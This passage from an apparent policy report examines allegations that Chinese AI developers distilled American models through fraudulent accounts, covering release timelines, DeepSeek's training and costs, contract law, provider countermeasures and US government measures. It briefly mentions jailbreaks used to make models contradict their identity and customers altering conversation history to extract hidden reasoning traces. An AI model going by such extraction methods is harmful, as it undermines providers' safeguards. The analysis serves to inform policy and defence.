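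Anthropic describes a much larger effect. It says the rapid progress of the Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and it uses this to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. Fedasiuk favours sanctions on companies that commit large-scale fraud to get access, but he thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe. He expects that stopping it would slow Chinese developers but not halt them.

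None of the US companies or agencies has measured how much the Claude data affected the accused companies' models. That would require training the same model with and without the data, which only the accused companies could do. The closest substitute is to check whether the models they allegedly distilled existed early enough to have been used in training.

### The dates in the advisory

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. DeepSeek released several versions of both. Ten of the twelve models have identifiable release dates:

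| DeepSeek version | Released | Listed American models that had come out since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 (24 February) |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview (April), Claude Sonnet 4 (22 May) |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4 (9 July), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August) |
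| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) |

The other two are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI never used. The agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, though "GPT-4 Mini" could also be GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024.

At least eight of the twelve models did not exist when DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period in which DeepSeek allegedly distilled them. The list makes sense only if "R1 and V3" includes every update and the campaign continued into the autumn of 2025.

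DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency came from the original V3 and R1. Of the models in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have been used to train them, and neither writes a long reasoning trace before answering. OpenAI's o1, the obvious source of such traces in late 2024, is not in the table. The advisory therefore adds little support to the accusation that R1 learned to reason from hidden OpenAI traces, but it does not rule it out.

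The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say that the company distilled Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so only a later version of M2 could have benefited.

### Whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable 5

The main objection to the accusation about Kimi K3 also concerns dates. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train it, but their entry on Moonshot gives neither a volume nor a date. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so before then it could have used Fable 5 for about three days in June and fifteen in July.

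Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, told TechCrunch that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. He counted only from 1 July, but adding three days in June would barely weaken his argument. Lambert also thinks that Fable 5, as a teacher, probably had no effect on K3. He explains that collected answers would go into supervised fine-tuning, which is the start of a long process that includes more data generation, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning.

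Moonshot could have collected the data in time, but training on it in time would have been much harder. MiniMax allegedly redirected its traffic to a new model within a day, and at the rate that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, eighteen days would yield about 11.5 million exchanges. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot must have finished most of its training before Fable 5 existed. Moonshot might have done a short final round of fine-tuning in early July. It could also have kept training until it published the weights on 27 July, but that would not explain the benchmark results it had announced on 16 July.

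Both accounts could be partly right. Moonshot may have collected a lot of Fable 5 data and used a little of it in K3, or saved it for its next model, which Lambert thinks the data could help. The evidence that Moonshot collected the data would then be genuine, but it wouldn't explain why K3 is good. The government may also know of access that cannot be inferred from the public dates.

K3's uneven abilities do not settle the dispute. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the model is far behind frontier models in mathematics and, on a British institute's test, in cybersecurity, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. Fable 5 blocks many cybersecurity requests and passes them to a weaker model, so a model trained on Fable 5's outputs would learn little about the subject. But a model whose developer had focused on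 other areas would show the same weakness, and Fable 5 has no such block on mathematics.

The timeline is not evidence against distillation from older models. Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February, and the agencies list five earlier versions of Claude as well as several GPT and Gemini models. At its launch, K3 ranked third on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. If the older models were K3's teachers, Moonshot would have added enough training of its own for K3 to surpass them on a broad range of tasks, as Nvidia's student model did in competitive programming. In the same essay, Lambert concludes that distillation from closed American models contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree".

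### Replies from China

The Chinese government has denied the accusations each time. In April, its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. In July, the embassy called the claims about K3 "entirely unfounded". In September, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

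China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and that Chinese companies had done basic research for many years. It also cited the short gap between American and Chinese releases, and Chinese models that already lead the world in some abilities. The short gap is a good argument against distillation from a model that has only just come out, as with Fable 5 and K3, but a poor argument against distillation in general, because a developer that continuously collects answers from older models could also release its own model soon after the leader's latest one.

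The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies have trained on the outputs of Chinese models. It named none, but Nvidia openly trained its 14-billion-parameter model on answers from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights under a licence that permits distillation, so Nvidia needed no false accounts. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who objects to distillation itself, but it does not address the charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts.

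The companies have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and Moonshot had not commented on Kratsios's claim by the following day. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot has published K3's weights and code but not its training data, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes, so outsiders cannot check that data for Claude's answers.

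## What followers' papers, documents and models show

Chinese developers publish a great deal about how they train their models, and some say they used American models as teachers. Their publications can describe how they used those models' answers, which a provider can't learn from its traffic logs. But a company that opened accounts under false names has good reason to leave that out of its papers. So the published record is much better evidence that distillation is common than that any particular company didn't do it.

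### Reuters's review of Chinese documents

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026). It concluded that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers collect answers and code from American models, companies develop software to automate the work, and specialist workers prepare material for training smaller Chinese models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), found military researchers doing the same with outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

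The earliest of the three papers that Reuters describes in detail dates from November 2024, two months before R1. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

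In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and training a smaller model to organise such teams.

These examples show that the practice is normal, but they reveal little about how Chinese companies built their best models. The datasets are small or specialised, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't tell anyone to distil American models. Making a small, cheap model for a factory is a different aim from catching up with OpenAI.

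Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and Reuters reports no measurements from either side. The two views are closer than they sound, since the main cause could still account for less than half of the progress.

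### DeepSeek's account of R1

DeepSeek has answered the accusations in more detail than the other companies, partly because Nature peer-reviewed its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), before publishing it. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

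In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base, the model from which it made R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It says it did not deliberately add any text written by OpenAI's models. However, it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers from those models, and it accepts that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly.

A developer can easily pick up a rival's outputs in this way without querying the rival's model. People post chatbots' answers on forums, in articles and in code repositories, and nobody can reliably filter them all out. But web pages cannot explain R1's reasoning, because V3-Base's training data ended in July 2024 and OpenAI released the first version of o1 that September. V3-Base could have learned some of ChatGPT's knowledge and phrasing from these pages, but they could not have contained o1's answers or its hidden reasoning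 traces.

DeepSeek's explanation for the reasoning is RL. It first trained a model called R1-Zero directly from V3-Base, with no example solutions in between. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave each one a reward rᵢ, mainly for being correct. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

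If 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, each correct answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The usual alternative, PPO, trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. DeepSeek researchers introduced GRPO in 2024 to avoid training this second model. In a comparison on a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well, so GRPO's main advantage is that it uses fewer computing resources and is easier to tune.

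Over its full training run, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, told Nature he could not be certain that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested to him that DeepSeek would not have needed them. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's denial as convincing as any publication could make it.

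R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. The table shows the percentage scores of each version, with ArenaHard, a test of general chat answers that GPT-4 judges, in the last column:

| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on V3-Base | 77.9 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT of V3-Base on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 57.5 | 77.0 |
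| Dev2 | RL on Dev1 | 74.0 | 63.5 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | SFT of V3-Base on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 75.6 |
| R1 | RL on Dev3 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 92.3 |

The training data for Dev3, the most revealing version, included about 600,000 reasoning traces that DeepSeek had collected from its own model after the first round of RL. SFT on this dataset brought V3-Base close to R1's final scores in mathematics and programming. Traces of the same quality from OpenAI would presumably have worked about as well. The table shows how valuable a teacher's hidden traces could have been in 2025, while R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek had another way to get such traces.

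The denial covers only the reasoning examples used to train the original R1, and nothing DeepSeek did later. About 200,000 of R1's training examples concerned writing, factual questions and other subjects, and DeepSeek took many of these from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek says that its older model V2.5 wrote such answers and that people checked them, but this doesn't establish what V2.5 was trained on. DeepSeek also buys data from outside suppliers, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, and a supplier could have used an American model to write it.

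Other companies' papers have similar gaps. Moonshot wrote in its 2025 report on Kimi K2, a predecessor of K3, that candidate answers for fine-tuning came from its own models. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the company also used other teacher models.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The low cost of V3 made DeepSeek famous for efficiency. In its technical report on the model, DeepSeek counts 2.788 million hours of use of Nvidia's H800 chips and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text that the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. R1 added another 147,000 hours, or $294,000:

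| Part of R1's training | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The pretraining figure is plausible. Like R1, V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the total is roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, around a third of an H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Well-run training often reaches that level, so no hidden source of computing power is needed to explain the figure.

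Much of the saving came from design techniques that a customer cannot learn by collecting a chatbot's answers. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek found a way to spread work evenly among its subnetworks without the extra loss term that developers usually add. It had also developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory needed to run the model by compressing what it stores about earlier text. DeepSeek borrowed the technique of predicting several tokens at once from published research.

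DeepSeek states in the report that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of chips. Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI imply that final training runs took about a tenth of its research computing in 2024. If the same was true of DeepSeek, its computing bill for V3 and R1 would have been closer to $60 million. That is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's figures cover a year of work on many products.

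Counting the distilled data that US agencies say DeepSeek's figure leaves out would add less to the cost than one might expect. R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens. If o1 had written all of them, they would have cost about $260,000 at its list price of $60 per million output tokens, less than 5% of V3's reported cost. That is also nearly as much as the reported cost of R1's whole training, so saving money was not much of a reason to distil, though saving time might have been. The total would still leave out the large sum OpenAI had spent on developing o1.

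### Traces in the models

Models may contain clues about training data that their developers do not disclose. Soon after V3's release, users noticed that it often identified itself as ChatGPT, and several Chinese models have since identified themselves as Claude. V3 could have learned this from the web, which by 2024 was full of ChatGPT's descriptions of itself. Lambert attributes the Claude cases to SFT on collected outputs, and thinks they would probably not occur in a model whose developer had only final answers.

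However, a model's use of a false name is very weak evidence of how much its developer distilled. A phrase that recurs across a modest dataset may be enough to teach a model the wrong name. Developers can also correct the error easily, and R1's fine-tuning data included examples about the model's own identity. A model that gives the wrong name may therefore have been trained on less distilled data than one that gives the right name.

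Writing style has the same weakness. Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, trained three classifiers to recognise models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It counted a match only when all three agreed. In its 2025 tests, the classifiers attributed 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI. But they found no match for 99.3% of texts from Microsoft's Phi-4, even though Microsoft says Phi-4 had a GPT-4 model as a teacher. A model can evidently learn from a teacher without keeping the teacher's style. R1's resemblance to OpenAI's models is a reason for suspicion, but some of it could have come from web text.

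*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, describes two tests for distillation. The researchers used jailbreaks to get models to contradict their official identity, and compared the models' answers with GPT-4o's. They found strong signs of distillation in most well-known models, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. Neither test can distinguish answers that a developer bought from answers it found on the web, or measure how much worse the model would have been without them.

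### Where distillation fits in a modern recipe

According to Lambert, developers use answers from closed models at the start of post-training, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or the stage just before it, and most of the work comes afterwards. A typical dataset has about a million prompts, and finding good prompts is often harder than getting answers to them. Developers that merge their own specialist models by on-policy distillation add another stage between the closed model's answers and the finished product.

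Before developers scaled up RL, SFT supplied most of a model's improvement over its base version, so a million good examples from Claude or GPT could take a follower close to the frontier. RL now supplies a growing share, and Lambert infers that distillation's share is shrinking. His co-host Brand says in their *Open models recap* that a model learns how to respond in SFT and gains its strong capabilities in RL. R1's training fits this account only partly, because RL created the reasoning ability but SFT then transferred nearly all of it to a fresh copy of the base model. A developer with access to a leader's traces could still skip much of the RL in a field where the leader had already done it.

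Lambert was responding to the technology writer Ben Thompson, who had argued that distillation matters more as RL grows, because followers can use the strongest American models to grade their own models' attempts. Lambert objected that a large RL run involves perhaps 20 to 40 million attempts, so grading them with a model such as Fable would be far too expensive and slow. The expense depends on how long the attempts are. At Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, reading 20 to 40 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost $1.6 million to $3.2 million, which a large developer could afford. If the attempts were by agents and ran to 100,000 tokens each, reading them would cost $16 million to $32 million.

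His other objections are stronger. Every delay in grading leaves expensive chips idle, and a grader tailored to the developer's own tasks may work just as well. The published counts also partly support him. Anthropic says DeepSeek sought grades for RL, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover less than 1% of a run of 20 million attempts. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges would cover a whole run, but Anthropic has not accused Alibaba of using Claude as a grader.

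Lambert and Brand also argue that if distillation explained the best Chinese models, anyone could catch up with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs, and SFT alone has not achieved this. This is a good argument that distillation isn't enough to produce such models. It doesn't rule out that distillation was necessary, because a developer that failed to catch up might have lacked a strong enough base model or enough computing power for RL.

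Lambert helps build open models and opposes restrictions on distillation, so he has a stake in the debate. But he admits to a large uncertainty that favours neither side. Open researchers have repeatedly failed to improve their datasets by switching to stronger teachers. Even with full reasoning traces from Claude or Gemini, he says, he would not know whether training an Olmo model on them would make it smarter. Brand doubts that any company will publish the decisive comparison, because the company would have to reveal how it extracted the traces.

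### Which companies rely on it, and what else they borrow

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected (not to be confused with Lambert's Interconnects), visited most of the leading Chinese AI companies in 2026, including the three that Anthropic had accused of distillation in February. He concluded that they distil mainly because they lack good data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay software engineers and consultants to produce training data, and one team told him that the Chinese suppliers it had tried were a waste of time. Independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax therefore use distillation as a shortcut. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses, so Xu expects them to need distillation much less.

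Xu's point that Anthropic had not caught any of the large technology companies was soon outdated. Its accusation against Alibaba became public and involved more exchanges than the other three combined. In Lee and colleagues' identity tests, Alibaba's Qwen-Max was among the models that gave the most suspicious answers, while ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Alibaba may distil because distillation is cheap and convenient rather than because it has no alternative, which would be consistent with Xu's view that losing access would hurt the large companies less than the independents. He expects the independents to suffer only a temporary setback, because a data industry is far easier to build than advanced chipmaking equipment.

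That industry may already be growing. Lambert and Brand were surprised in April by how little outside data Chinese developers seemed to use, but by July they were hearing about new suppliers and more buying. Some of the data comes from the United States. In Shao's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, the interviewer says a researcher in Beijing told her that American companies pay tens of millions of dollars for exclusive use of a dataset, and that Chinese companies wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This is a single second-hand account, but it describes a way to benefit from a leader's spending without querying its models.

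Followers also save by knowing what to build. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. Once OpenAI has shown that a new kind of model works, a follower can avoid many of the experiments that failed along the way. Lambert and Brand also give reasons for the Chinese companies' progress that depend less on the leaders, including small, focused teams, lower costs, more chips and fewer customers competing with researchers for them. Even if distillation contributed little to a model such as K3, its developer could still depend on the leaders for direction and for data the leaders paid to create.

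### Western students of Chinese models

American and Chinese developers now learn from each other's models. China's commerce ministry, which gave no examples in July, said in September that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. Besides Nvidia's use of R1, public examples include Inkling and Olmo 3. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 as a teacher for Inkling, its first model. Olmo 3's developers used Guha and colleagues' dataset of QwQ-32B's answers.

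Distillation is only one way to use a Chinese model. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, adopted one of Moonshot's models. A company that downloads a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once and does not need to train a student model.

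Open-weight teachers make it harder to trace where an ability came from, because a developer that trains on Kimi's answers may inherit something that Kimi learned from Claude. Lambert thinks open models may be easier to learn from than closed ones. A developer whose models trail the best open ones may need no other teacher. Moonshot and the other companies that build the best open models cannot get far ahead by learning from one another. They still need closed frontier models, or their own research, to gain abilities that no open model has.

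## Contract terms, restricted access and government measures

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their closed models on terms that forbid customers from training rival models on the outputs. Chinese companies have allegedly ignored those terms for years, and since April 2026 the US government has been looking for ways to punish them.

### What the terms forbid

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. They may not resell access without approval or help anyone break these rules. They may use Claude only in countries that Anthropic supports, which do not include China, and must cooperate if Anthropic asks them to verify their identity. Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken the rules.

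In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI barred customers from using outputs to develop AI models that "compete with OpenAI's products and services", with two exceptions. Customers could train a model that mainly classifies or organises data, as long as they did not distribute or sell it, and they could use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. The agreement also banned trading in API keys and any use from outside the supported countries. OpenAI replaced the agreement on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* records that customers still owned their outputs in August.

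Google's general terms seem to go further. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service*, they prohibit using AI-generated content from Google's services to develop machine learning models, apparently whether or not those models compete with Google's. Google does not specify exactly which content the ban covers.

OpenAI and Anthropic give customers ownership of the text their models produce but limit what customers may do with it. The limit is a contractual promise that binds only the customer who made it. The software developer Eric Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that a customer can therefore publish outputs under an open licence for others to train on. Hartford is not a legal authority, and a customer who published Claude's answers for this purpose might break Anthropic's rule against helping others do what its terms prohibit.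 Even then, a stranger who downloaded the dataset would have made no promise to either company.

### What a breach amounts to

Breach of contract is the most direct claim, but a provider can bring it only against whoever accepted the terms. If a follower used resellers and false names, the provider first has to prove who was behind the accounts. The damages may also be small. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Alibaba's alleged campaign would have cost about $29 million at the highest estimate, so under this limit Alibaba would owe at most about $29 million in damages. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts outside Europe, does not let people limit liability for their own fraud, so the limit might not protect a customer that lied about its identity. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was harsher,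 because neither of its limits on damages applied to a customer that deliberately broke the ban.

Both companies send most disputes to arbitration but can ask a court to order a customer to stop. A company in Beijing with no assets in the United States can ignore an arbitration award or a court order unless a Chinese court enforces it.

Copyright would apply even to people who never accepted the terms, but it is the weakest basis for a claim. US law protects only works with a human author, so text that a model wrote by itself has no copyright. Anthropic transfers its rights in outputs only to customers that comply with its terms, but this has no effect if there are no rights to transfer. AI companies also have a reason to avoid copyright claims. They defend their own training on other people's books and websites as fair use, and a follower could use the same defense for training on their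 outputs. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that in June 2025 a California court found that fair use might cover books Anthropic had acquired lawfully. Claims over pirated books went ahead, and Anthropic agreed to settle them for $1.5 billion. The Fudan scholars find no clear precedent on distillation from a competitor.

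Trade secret law fits hidden reasoning traces better than ordinary answers, because a provider can hardly claim that answers it sells to the public are secret. The federal statute counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret but permits reverse engineering, so a court would have to decide which of the two a jailbreak resembles more. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes that Congress settle this by treating companies that the government identifies as attackers as having engaged in trade secret theft. That would help make sanctions under a 2022 law available.

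Fraud law covers the use of false names and hidden locations, but not training on the outputs. A follower that bought outputs under its own name and trained on them would have broken its contract without necessarily deceiving anyone. A Chinese engineer who lied about his location only to get help with programming might have committed fraud without distilling anything. Paying for every token would not be a complete defence to fraud, because in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld fraud convictions of defendants who had not set out to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors can charge people in China, but they can rarely bring them to trial.

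### Developers that keep to the terms

The terms are most effective against developers that American courts can reach. A start-up in San Francisco or a university laboratory may not train a competing model on Claude's answers without Anthropic's approval, and doing so secretly would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. If the accusations are right, Chinese competitors have used those answers anyway. Some Western developers have turned to open-weight models as teachers, many of them Chinese. Thinking Machines, for example, used Kimi to train Inkling.

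Congress could restrict that route as well. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill for 2027 would stop the Pentagon from buying or using models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A developer could then lose the Pentagon as a customer for distilling Moonshot's Kimi, which does not breach Anthropic's terms, but not for secretly distilling Claude.

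### Restricting access to the model

A provider can restrict access to its model without going to court, and a follower cannot distil a model that it cannot query. The provider could reserve its best model for its own researchers or sell it only to customers it has vetted. Either choice reduces revenue from the model that was most expensive to build, and customers can move to a rival that sells its best model without such restrictions.

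Companies have so far restricted access to models mainly to prevent misuse. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, but anyone in a supported country can buy Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. A developer trying to catch up through distillation therefore loses access to few capabilities outside those two fields. Export controls, by contrast, took Fable 5 off the market for all customers for nineteen days in June.

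Anthropic has introduced narrower restrictions aimed at distillation. One, which it calls preserved thinking, stops customers from altering a conversation's history to extract reasoning. It applies to all API accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For several other models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation in newer accounts. For those models, an older account is therefore more useful to a follower than a new one. According to Zhou, the company also reduces the quotas of suspicious accounts, closes accounts and charges for some malicious requests that return nothing usable.

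Anthropic says these measures cut the reasoning tokens that customers could extract by 90% to 99%, but this figure does not measure how much worse a follower's model became. In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, RL restored most of the performance that student models lost when reasoning was summarised. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures reduce its API revenue, require engineering work and may disrupt honest customers. It puts its detection system's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, a provider with a million honest accounts would wrongly flag up to a thousand.

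### US government measures

The federal measures range from a memo without penalties to a rule on chips that is already in force.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum NSTM-4 | Shares information with AI companies, develops best practices, considers penalties | Issued 23 April 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Identifies and lists offenders; allows trade restrictions and sanctions | Approved by a House committee on 22 April |
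| Treasury sanctions | Would punish Chinese developers found to have built models on "theft" | Threatened on 21 July |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bars federal agencies from using Chinese models and software built on them | Introduced 1 October |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Bars the Pentagon from using Chinese models and models derived from them | Proposal, not law, in mid-October |
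| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | Requires licences for large amounts of US computing power for Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

In NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promises to "explore a range of measures" against foreign companies but does not name a penalty. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats the next day to raise the issue with other governments and sent Beijing a formal message.

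The memo promises to help companies coordinate. If OpenAI bans a network of accounts, the same people can move to Anthropic unless OpenAI shares what it knows. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" and said that shared information could help. The companies already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but uncertainty about antitrust law limits it. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security article's author works, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like the statement they issued on cybersecurity in 2014.

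H.R. 8283 would require the Commerce Department to determine, within 180 days, which companies had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. A public list would follow. A committee of officials would then vote on adding each company to the Entity List, which would make American exports to that company subject to licences. The president could also use emergency powers to freeze a company's American assets and forbid dealings with it, but would not have to. Just Security argues that this discretion gives the government something to bargain with.

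The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0, but it still had to pass both chambers and be signed by the president. The assessment might be more useful than the penalties, because it would examine the role distillation plays in each company's model development. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not yet establish this role.

The executive branch can already use the Entity List and emergency sanctions without a new law. Zhou reports that, as of mid-October, it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Diplomacy may be one reason, as Chan suggested in April that President Trump might not want to upset relations with Xi Jinping before visiting Beijing in May. Another may be the burden on American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to a listed company, and blocking sanctions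 would create legal uncertainty for American firms whose products run on Chinese open-weight models. Listing a company also doesn't necessarily stop it from building good models. The Commerce Department put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025 over alleged support for China's military, and Z.AI has released several strong models since.

### The link to chip export controls

For several years the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. Distillation weakens that policy, because a follower buys the results of computation that an American company did on its own chips. Reuters made this point in its November review of Chinese documents. IAPS adds that distillation also depends on chips, because a follower needs them to train on the answers it has collected, so access to more chips makes each answer more useful.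 In its memo on the April measures, IAPS criticised NSTM-4 for leaving out both chip exports and the renting of chips in other countries.

The November rule covers rented computing power. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, a supplier now needs an export licence to send American chips to a data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. The article also cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

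DeepSeek's published figures show roughly what this threshold allows. On 750 of the H800 chips DeepSeek used, which calculate about as fast as H100s, pretraining V3 would have taken about five months, and all the further training that produced R1 about eight days. The rule therefore allows post-training on the scale of R1's, and post-training is the stage at which followers use distilled data. It is much more restrictive for pretraining a model like K3, which has four times as many parameters as V3, and for today's larger RL runs. Followers short of chips have more reason to distil, so the rule could increase demand for American models' outputs while reducing what followers can do with them.

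### The dispute over policy

Those who want the government to intervene argue that companies cannot solve the problem alone. Providers can close accounts, but Just Security argues that Chinese developers gain a great deal from distillation and lose almost nothing when caught. IAPS argues that only the government can impose consequences serious enough to change their behaviour. It wants annual assessments for at least five years instead of three, and a ban on federal agencies using models from the companies concerned. Anthropic supports tighter chip controls and has also called on other model providers and cloud platforms to adopt defences like its own, since distillation otherwise moves to whoever is least protected.

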